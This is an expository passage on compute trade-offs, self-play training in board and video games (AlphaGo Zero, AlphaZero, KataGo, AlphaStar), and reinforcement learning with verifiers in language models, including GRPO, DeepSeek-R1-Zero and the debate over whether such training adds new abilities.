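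Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training. He explains that one can readily substitute for the other because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network across all of them. Later estimates of the exchange rate are roughly similar. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated Jones's experiment and also studied language models that sample many answers. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared language models on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions.

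| Estimate | Method | Extra inference that replaces 10 times more training |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Tree search in Hex | 15 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Tree search in Hex, weaker players | About 40 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Many answers, costly to check | About 30 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Many answers, cheap to check | About 100 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Longer reasoning on GPQA | 14 times as many tokens |

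Ruiloba Portilla gives the GPQA figure as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but the token counts (1.6 million and 111,300) differ by a factor of 14. For tasks whose answers are easy to check, inference replaces training at the worst rate in the table but can replace the most training. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a million times more inference can replace a thousand times more training for tasks such as writing programs that pass tests.

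Training and search can substitute for each other only within limits. In the Hex replication, the trade-off disappeared as players approached perfect play, because the best results needed both a well-trained network and a large search. For language models, Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens and that models with more training scored higher at any token budget.

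Training uses computation once, but inference uses it every time the model runs. By Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, one pass through a model takes about the square root of its training computation, so a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would need about 3 × 10¹² per token. Training with a tenth as much saves 9 × 10²⁴ operations, but if each token then takes 15 times as much computation, the extra inference uses up the saving after about 200 billion tokens. That is more than OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes, but a chatbot with a billion users would generate that many once each user had received 200 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs. Heavy search therefore makes most sense for a small number of valuable problems.

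However, the cost of any given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, according to estimates by Epoch AI and in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI therefore argues that Ord overstates how long inference costs will remain a burden. But Gundlach and colleagues also found that much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks came from models that cost more to run.

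The amount of inference also affects comparisons with people, since the same model might score below human experts at one compute budget and above them at another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting a model's score as a curve over a range of budgets, because a test that allows too little computation can make a model's ability appear to level off.

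## Self-play in board games and video games

In self-play, a system plays against copies of itself and trains on the games. The rules determine who won, and no person has to supply good moves. A program that searches ahead usually finds better moves than its network would choose alone, so it can learn more from its own games than from the human games it started with.

Self-play also avoids the combination-lock problem, in which a learner receives no reward until it succeeds by luck. Every game of Go has a winner, and two copies playing at random each win about half the time, so even their first games give some information about which positions are good. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the games stay close and the results stay informative.

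### AlphaGo's reinforcement stage

DeepMind first used self-play in AlphaGo's second stage of training, when the network trained on human games learned from the results of games against earlier versions of itself. Silver and colleagues drew each opponent at random from a pool of these versions because a network that plays only its latest version can learn tricks that work against that opponent but fail against others.

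The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained network, a gain of at least 240 Elo points. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi without using any search, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations a move. By the Elo formula, that puts it about 300 points above Pachi, at roughly 1,600. Either estimate leaves it more than 1,100 points below Fan Hui, so although self-play had improved on imitation, the network alone still played at an amateur level.

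### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started from random weights and used no human games. It has a single network that takes a position s and gives two outputs, a probability p for each move and a value v between −1 and +1 that estimates who will win. According to Silver and colleagues, training repeats four steps, which run in parallel:

1. Play: the best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before every move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
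2. Record: for each position, the program stores the share of the search's visits that went to each move, written π, and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
3. Train: a copy of the network learns to predict π and z, using positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games.
4. Test: after every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%. That margin is worth about 35 Elo points.

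The third step minimises the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's weights. The first term penalises the network for misjudging who would win. The second is the cross-entropy loss from imitation learning, with the search's visit shares in place of a person's move. The third discourages large weights, and c is only 0.0001.

AlphaGo Zero's network learns its move probabilities by a kind of imitation. Its teacher is the same network with search added, so the teacher gets stronger whenever the network does, unlike a fixed teacher such as Stockfish.

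In the earlier example, the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, although B wins most often, and 1,000 simulations visit these moves 276, 554 and 170 times. The training target for B is therefore 55.4%, and each training step raises B's score in proportion to 0.554 − 0.3, or about 0.25. When the network learned from wins and losses alone, the corresponding average was only 0.036, much smaller than the variation due to luck in any single game. If the network learns the new target exactly and searches again with the same settings, B gets about 74% of the visits. In a third round, it gets about 86%.

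The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast makes the same comparison in *Building AlphaGo from scratch*. Training a language model on final results alone requires working out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer, whereas AlphaGo's search suggests a better choice at every move.

The search can improve the moves only if the network's value estimates are roughly right, and the network learns those from the results of finished games. Its first estimates are meaningless, but the rules give an exact score for every final position. The network can presumably learn to judge positions near the end of the game first, and then the earlier positions that lead to them.

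The program also has to try moves that the network rates poorly, because some of them are good. AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picks each move with probability proportional to how often the search visited it. After that, it plays the most visited move.

Search during training is not essential. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a program that learned Go from scratch in five months with one network and no such search.

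### The same network trained on human games

To compare self-play with human data, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games from the KGS server. They used the same loss, with a target of 100% for the move the person played. They gave the value term a weight of only 0.01, which kept the network from memorising game results as AlphaGo's first value network had done. After three days of training, they tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

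| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Higher at first | Higher within 24 hours |

The human-trained network played better at first because it had good moves to copy, while the self-play network, AlphaGo Zero, started from random ones. The human-trained network also predicted more professional moves correctly by the end. But AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo Zero might have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

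The self-play network was also better at predicting who would win professional games. An answer of "even" for every position would have an error of 0.25, so both networks had learned something, and self-play had learned more. (One sentence in the paper gives the advantage to the human-trained network, but the paper's own error figures show the reverse.)

This experiment rules out the network's design as the explanation, but the two sets of games differed in more than who played them. The human set had about 160,000 games by strong amateurs, while self-play produced 4.9 million games in three days, so some of the advantage may come from having 30 times as many results to learn from. Millions of professional games might have been better training data, but nobody has that many. Self-play also took far more computation. At 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, the 4.9 million games required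 roughly a trillion network evaluations.

The self-play program rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After 3 hours of training it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours its games showed an understanding of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It learned standard corner sequences that professionals use and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although people are taught these long capturing sequences in their first lessons.

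A larger version that trained for 40 days was stronger and slightly closer to professional play, predicting 51.3% of professional moves, compared with 49.0% for the three-day version.

### Forty days of training

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, using 4 of Google's AI chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48.

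DeepMind then trained a network with twice as many layers for 40 days, on 29 million games. It rated the main versions at 5 seconds a move:

| Version | Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Trained on them first | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Trained on them first | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Trained on them first | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It used the same training method, search and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games and it received hand-designed information about the position. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against it, close to the 87% expected from their ratings.

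A system that starts from human games can pass human level if it then trains by self-play, as Master did. Master was more than 1,100 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which was already better than the best human players. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, was 327 points stronger than Master. Dropping the human games could have added at most those 327 points, and some of them may come from other differences between the two programs.

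In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit the new algorithm with making the system much more powerful, but the network's design also contributed much of the improvement. When DeepMind trained four designs on the same fixed set of self-play games, a newer type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero is 1,446 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, so better design may account for most of the gap.

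### Chess and shogi

DeepMind next applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the program, AlphaZero. DeepMind used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random noise, and no longer tested each new network against the previous best one.

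| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |

AlphaZero passed the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training. Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, so AlphaZero went from random moves to better than the best human players in less than 4 hours. Training was this fast because 5,000 chips played the training games. One chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work.

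With a draw counted as half a win, AlphaZero scored 64% against Stockfish, a lead of about 100 Elo points. Draws are common between strong chess programs and narrow the gap between their scores. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. During training, AlphaZero found each of the 12 openings people play most often.

### Rating gains below and above human level

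KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play. Its developers have published ratings for networks saved at many points in training, which show how fast a program gains strength below and above human level. The figures below come from KataGo's third run, which lasted 157 days in 2019 and 2020. The last column adjusts for the number of graphics processors, which rose from 28 to 46 during the run.

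| Days of self-play | Elo rating | Points gained per day | Points gained per doubling of processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −1,184 | | |
| 1.75 | −280 | 904 | 740 |
| 7.5 | 512 | 138 | 380 |
| 15.5 | 959 | 56 | 410 |
| 38.5 | 1,293 | 15 | 220 |
| 117 | 1,687 | 5 | 200 |
| 145.5 | 1,690 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 157 | 1,919 | 20 | 1,900 |

These ratings have no fixed human reference, but the developers' notes allow an estimate of where superhuman play begins. The notes describe the first KataGo run as reaching up to "just barely superhuman" strength, which the second run passed after three and a half days. Interpolating between the second run's published ratings puts that strength at about −150 on this scale. The third run would have reached it a little after its second day.

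The gain per day fell from about 900 points before human level to 138 in the days around and after it, and to 5 by the fourth month. The gain per day would fall even if every doubling of training added the same number of points, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The slowdown therefore doesn't mean that progress ran into a barrier.

The gain per doubling is a better test. It was 740 points in the first interval, which ended just below human level, and 380 in the second, which crossed it. Progress seems to slow near human level, but only two entries in the table are below that level, and the program was still learning the basics on the first day. The next doubling, entirely above human level, added 410 points, slightly more than the one that crossed it. KataGo's second run shows a milder version of the same pattern, with gains of about 550, 380 and 430 points per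 doubling over its first 19 days. The last figure includes a boost from a change in training settings near the end.

KataGo used no human games in this part of its training, so any slowdown near human level would have to come from the game itself or the training settings, not from running out of human moves to copy.

KataGo's strongest network gained only 3 rating points between days 117 and 145.5 of training because the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, was too high. A high learning rate makes progress quickly but keeps the weights from settling on the best values. The developers then cut the rate twice, and KataGo gained 229 points in under two weeks. They had also been experimenting with outside data in this period but attribute the large gains to the lower learning rate.

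Network size was another limit. At day 145.5, a network with 20 blocks of layers trained on the same data as the 40-block one was rated about 150 points lower, and by the end the gap had grown to about 270.

The developers warn that ratings from games between networks of the same family may not be exact, so a network rated 400 points above another might not win exactly ten games for every one it loses. DeepMind allowed for the same problem by including the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in its calculations, because ratings from self-play alone were unrealistically high.

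### Scaling laws for self-play

In smaller games, researchers can trace the whole curve of playing strength against training computation, because they can train a program until it plays perfectly. Jones did this for Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and found that ratings follow an S-shaped curve. They stay flat until the program has enough computation to beat random play, then rise by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training computation, and level off at perfect play. Jones had wanted to know whether ratings would jump, which might suggest a sudden insight, but they rose smoothly.

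Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed to improve on random play by 4 and the computation needed for perfect play by 7. The curves of playing strength against computation don't depend on how well people play, so a program would pass human-expert level without a change in the curve's direction.

A rise in rating with the logarithm of computation is equivalent to a power law in playing strength. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) uses a measure of strength γ for which

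P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

The Elo rating is 400 · log₁₀ γ plus a constant. If γ grows as computation C to the power α, the rating rises by 400α points for each tenfold increase in C. Jones's 500 points give α = 1.25. Doubling the computation then multiplies γ by about 2.4, and the player with more computation wins about 70% of games. Jones rounds this to two in three and notes that a player with twice the computation would also win two in three games if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won. The resemblance may be a coincidence.

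*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports the same kind of law for two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago. Ratings rose with the logarithm of the network's size when computation was unlimited, and with the logarithm of computation when the network was the best size for the computation available. Developers can use such laws to choose a network's size before a large training run.

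### KataGo and the best human player

KataGo's main improvements over AlphaZero address the problem that a whole game gives only one result. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained the network to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board as well as the winner. If the network misjudges one corner, the ownership prediction shows that the error was there, whereas a loss could be due to any move. Without these extra targets, a two-day test run needed 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength.

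KataGo uses a quick search for most moves and a full search for about a quarter of them, and it learns move probabilities only from the full searches. The quick searches let it finish more games and gather more results. Training with a fixed number of simulations per move took 1.37 times as long. Together, all the changes Wu tested made training about nine times faster.

Wu's program overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. It used about 1.4 processor-years, compared with 74 for ELF. Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a strong Go program now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing.

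KataGo's current public run began in November 2020, and volunteers have contributed more than 106 million training games. KataGo switched to transformer networks in August 2026, and its newest network is also its strongest. The networks from before the switch still had room for improvement. Jang reports in *AutoGo* that the project's best model wins 77% of its games against one of KataGo's strongest networks from April 2026, a lead of about 210 Elo points.

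Much of KataGo's advantage over people comes from search during play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the strength of KataGo's best network of the time on the scale of goratings.org, a website that rates professional players. Without search, the network's rating was 2,738, about the level of a weak professional. With a search of 8 simulations per move, it would have been among the world's top 500 players, and with 512 its rating was about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best player's.

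In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that Shin lost the first game after KataGo's unusual second move spoiled a month of preparation. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, and Shin had five hours a game.

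Some analysts had thought a person might need a six-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin said before the match that people can't beat AI in an even game, and afterwards that he couldn't be confident of winning consistently with two stones. Three games are also too few to measure the gap precisely.

A lead of 600 Elo points and a handicap of two or three stones can both accurately describe the same gap in strength. Elo ignores the margin of victory, so a program that reliably outscores its opponent by a few points over a whole game will win nearly every time, but giving the opponent an 18-point head start may be enough to stop it from winning.

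If perfect play is only a few stones better than the best human players, KataGo may also be running out of room to improve. Nobody can calculate perfect play for a full game on a 19-by-19 board, so *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) measures the gap between KataGo and perfect play on endgame puzzles that another program can solve exactly.

The best human players have improved too. Park Jung-sang, a professional player who commentated on the match, said that without ten years of training with AI, even three stones would have been difficult for a person.

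### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what their opponent is doing. A player chooses among an enormous number of possible actions thousands of times in a game, so random play would almost never find a sensible strategy. DeepMind's AlphaStar therefore combined imitation with self-play (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019, *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

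In the first stage, a network learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. It was rated above 84% of human players, which made it only about as good as a typical player in its training data.

In the second stage, AlphaStar trained for 44 days in a league of many agents. In a game like this, ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies, because strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that only learns to beat its latest version may then forget how to beat older ones. The league kept old versions as opponents. It also included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, which then had to learn to fix those weaknesses.

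AlphaStar's final agents reached Grandmaster, the highest league in StarCraft II, with each of the game's three races, and were rated above 99.8% of ranked players. DeepMind limited how fast the agents could act so that they couldn't win by speed alone.

| Stage | Position among ranked human players |
|---|---|
| After imitation | Above 84% |
| After the league | Above 99.8% |

Self-play thus took AlphaStar from good amateur play to the top of the human range, but not past the best professionals. Training continued to use human data throughout the league, penalising agents for moving too far from the imitation network and rewarding them for following strategies from human games. This kept them from losing useful strategies they were unlikely to rediscover by chance.

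AlphaStar's results don't show whether progress slows at human level. Training ended after 44 days, and the human data that made exploration possible may also have kept the agents close to human play.

### Weaknesses in superhuman programs

A program can be far stronger than people in ordinary games and still make mistakes that a beginner would notice. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo, whose weights were held fixed. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the attacker.

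An adversarial program beats KataGo mainly by letting it surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a ring of its own, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. People can learn this method too. In February 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur one level below the top amateur rank, used it to beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

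The failure follows from how self-play works. The value network learns from positions in its own games, and strong copies of KataGo rarely build such rings against each other, so the game results don't correct the network's mistake. Search doesn't reliably correct it either, because it uses the same network to judge positions.

KataGo's developers added positions of this type to its training, which helped against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated training against new attackers, and replacing the network with a transformer. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the same trick. The results suggest that KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 would not by itself remove the weakness.

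Shin's wins in 2026 did not depend on this trick. In the second game he followed one of KataGo's own long corner sequences for more than 50 moves without an error, and in the third he concentrated on territory.

### Exact rules

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, but it had the exact rules of Go. Its search used the rules to compute the position after each move, and its training used them to determine who had won.

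Even Go's rules needed some adjustment for self-play. Human players end a game by agreeing on which stones are dead, and they play on if they disagree. Self-play has no such agreement, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero under Tromp-Taylor rules, which give every final position a definite score.

A computer also has to be able to apply the rules quickly. AlphaZero played its 44 million chess games in nine hours, about 1,400 a second. Chemistry experiments and business plans can't be tested at that speed. Where a task has no exact rules, developers first have to build a simulator, as they do when they train driving systems by self-play. The system may then learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

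## Reinforcement learning in language models

Self-play works in Go because every game has a winner. A mathematics problem has no opponent, but a computer can often check the answer, and it can run a program against a set of tests. Since about 2024, developers have used such checks, called verifiers, to continue training language models after pretraining. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the verifier marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely.

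### One training step

A common version of the method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to one question, and each solution earns a reward r of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. GRPO then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Aᵢ is the advantage of solution i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary. The model's weights θ then change by AlphaGo's reinforcement learning rule, with the advantage in place of the result of the game:

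Δθ ∝ Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∂ log p(oᵢ | q) / ∂θ

Here q is the question and oᵢ is the i-th solution. The full method also limits how much one step can change the model's behaviour and adds a small penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model.

Suppose the model writes 16 solutions and 4 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The numbers change with how many are right:

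| Right solutions out of 16 | Advantage of each right solution | Advantage of each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

Training pushes harder towards successful solutions when they are rarer. But if all 16 solutions fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as with the combination lock. If the model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct solution. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 98% contain none.

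Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, including the tokens in any wrong steps of a correct solution, just as every move in one of AlphaGo's games did. The model therefore learns much less per token than it does in pretraining.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents an early large reinforcement learning run. The Chinese company DeepSeek started from its V3 base model, which has 671 billion weights and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. At each step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the solution followed the required layout. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions.

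During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's R1-Zero raised its score on the AIME mathematics contest from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant. Taking the most common of 16 answers brought the score to 86.7%. The model's solutions grew steadily longer during training, with more checking and more attempts at alternative approaches, although longer solutions earned no extra reward. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum solution length after 8,200 steps, the score rose sharply.

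R1-Zero's output also mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained the better-known R1 partly on examples that people had helped to edit. Even R1-Zero may have gotten some of its reasoning methods from OpenAI's models, since DeepSeek found that the web pages in V3's pretraining data included many answers written by those models.

Those scores are now out of date. *AuXSpec* (2026) presents a model with 27 billion weights that turns descriptions of what a program should do into checks that a computer can run. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 85.7% of about 300 test problems with 256 attempts at each. Afterwards, it solved 88.2% with 8 attempts and 96.3% with 256.

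### Whether the training adds ability

A model that solves more problems at the first attempt may have gained a new ability, or it may be using an old one more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If reinforcement learning adds ability, the trained model should stay ahead of its starting model even when both have hundreds of attempts.

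Researchers compared models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the starting models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. In one controlled run, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several stages on those problems and on 821 new ones.

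| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Some right answers could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the starting model had solved 25 of these hardest problems, and at least one of its solutions was properly reasoned for 24 of them. On AIME, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its starting model solved the same 19 and four more.

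The first-attempt score can rise while the many-attempt score falls if training makes some problems much easier and others harder. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these figures to 60% and 0.1%. The average score on one attempt rises from 5.5% to about 30%. If the model gets 256 attempts and needs only one success per problem, the average falls from 96% to 61%, because the model has become much less likely to solve the second problem.

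Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining both helps and limits the model. Random play in Go still produces legal games, but random text is nearly always nonsense, so a language model needs pretraining to have any chance of a right answer. After pretraining, the model mostly samples solutions similar to those it already writes, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen what it samples. Distillation doesn't have this limit because its examples come from outside the model. A model distilled from R1 outscored its starting model at every number of attempts tested.

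Those experiments used small models and fairly short training, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. Later results conflict. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the first-attempt score of a 14-billion-weight model by 2.1 points but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *AuXSpec*, by contrast, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed when given 256 attempts, and missed only one that the starting model solved.

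### Longer training and harder tasks

One reason for the disagreement may be how often the models happened to succeed. To control this, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles. In these puzzles, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes stops working for good, and after two failures it is better to switch to another tool. The researchers varied how often the puzzles showed a player switching in time, then trained the models further on results alone.

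When 1 in 23 of the relevant decisions in the games showed the switch, most runs learned it. When 1 in 232 or fewer did, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer. Whether a run succeeded depended mainly on the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won:

S = Σ_g [1 − (1 − p_g)^N]

where p_g is the chance that a single attempt in group g does so and N is the number of attempts in the group. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning the switch, 10 gave it one chance in ten, and 80 gave it nine in ten.

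The formula also predicts that more training helps. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave the failing setting four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch. They estimate that a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original training for an even chance of being learned. The threshold of 35 successes depends on settings such as the learning rate, but it gives a rough scale. If a large model finds a method in one attempt in a thousand, groups of 16 would need about 2,200 questions to produce 35 successes. At one in a million, they would need about 2.2 million questions, or 35 million solutions, more than six times as many as R1-Zero wrote during training.

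Partial credit can replace some of that effort. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a small programming language for building robot-sorting factories, so that no model could have seen it in pretraining. On one family of these puzzles, a 4-billion-weight model solved nothing in 128 attempts. Rewarding only programs that passed every test didn't help, because none did. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. After this stage, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct, but the model could now succeed occasionally. When the researchers switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, the success rate stayed near zero for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

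A few worked examples can also extend what a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model solved only after dozens of attempts, or not at all in 256. In each of three rounds, they had a stronger model write solutions to 20 of these problems, trained the original model on them, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. This supports Yue's claim that new methods have to come from outside reinforcement learning, though very few examples were enough.

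### How old skills can make new ones

Both sides of the argument can be partly right, because a model that learns no new kind of step can still become able to solve long problems that were out of reach in practice, by getting better at each step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a problem with five steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and 128 attempts will probably contain no success. If training raises each step to 70%, the chance of solving the problem rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With 20 steps, the same improvement raises the chance from about one in 29 billion to one in 1,250.

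Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations in invented algebra problems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The success rate on a chain was close to the product of the success rates on its individual steps. Training also made the models worse at some individual skills, because it improves the average reward over all problems, which can rise even as some skills decline.

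Other studies find that models learn to combine skills only in some cases. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on the number puzzle Countdown reused smaller calculations in larger puzzles and in arrangements they had not trained on. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five problems only if they had first seen some worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the models could do each part. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy.

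### What would tell the two views apart

Whether a solution was already present in a language model before reinforcement learning depends on how many attempts the starting model would need to produce it and whether that many are practical. Enough sampling would eventually produce any solution, because the model gives every possible text some probability. The random network that AlphaGo Zero started from could also have played a superhuman game by luck, but it would be odd to say that its strength was there from the beginning.

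If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already gained in pretraining, the trained model should solve few problems that its starting model can't solve in a large but practical number of attempts, and its progress should stall as it approaches that level. If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than its starting model at every practical number of attempts, including on new kinds of problem. Further rounds of training should also keep helping, because the model would sometimes solve problems that it always failed in the previous round.

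The studies so far suggest that ordinary training for a few hundred steps mostly makes models more reliable at what they can already do, while longer training, partial credit or a few examples can extend their abilities. AuXSpec's trained model stayed well ahead at 256 attempts, but the test covered a narrow task, and more attempts might have narrowed the gap.

### AlphaProof

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because a computer can't easily tell whether a proof in ordinary language is correct. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof is the closest counterpart to AlphaZero in mathematics. The position is the list of statements that remain to be proved, a move is a step in the proof, and Lean calculates the new position. As in AlphaZero, a network guides a tree search and then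 trains on what the search finds, in this case proofs.

AlphaZero could generate its own games from the rules, but AlphaProof needed problems to work on. DeepMind had a language model translate about a million human-written problems into tens of millions of Lean statements. The translations didn't have to be faithful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement, and Lean would check the attempt just as strictly. The problems didn't need human proofs either, because AlphaProof trained on proofs found by its own search. But before this, the network had learned from existing text and a library of human-written Lean proofs.

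At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A companion system for geometry solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had nine hours in total. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations of the problems and trained on them until it could prove the originals.

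### Why tree search works less well in ordinary text

AlphaProof can use tree search because Lean gives an exact position after every step. Ordinary reasoning has neither exact positions nor a natural unit for a move. *DeepSearch* (2025) tried to build tree search into verifier-based training by cutting solutions into pieces of 256 tokens, so a 16,384-token solution had up to 64 moves. Longer pieces left fewer places to branch. Shorter pieces made the model reprocess earlier text so often that this took up most of the computing time.

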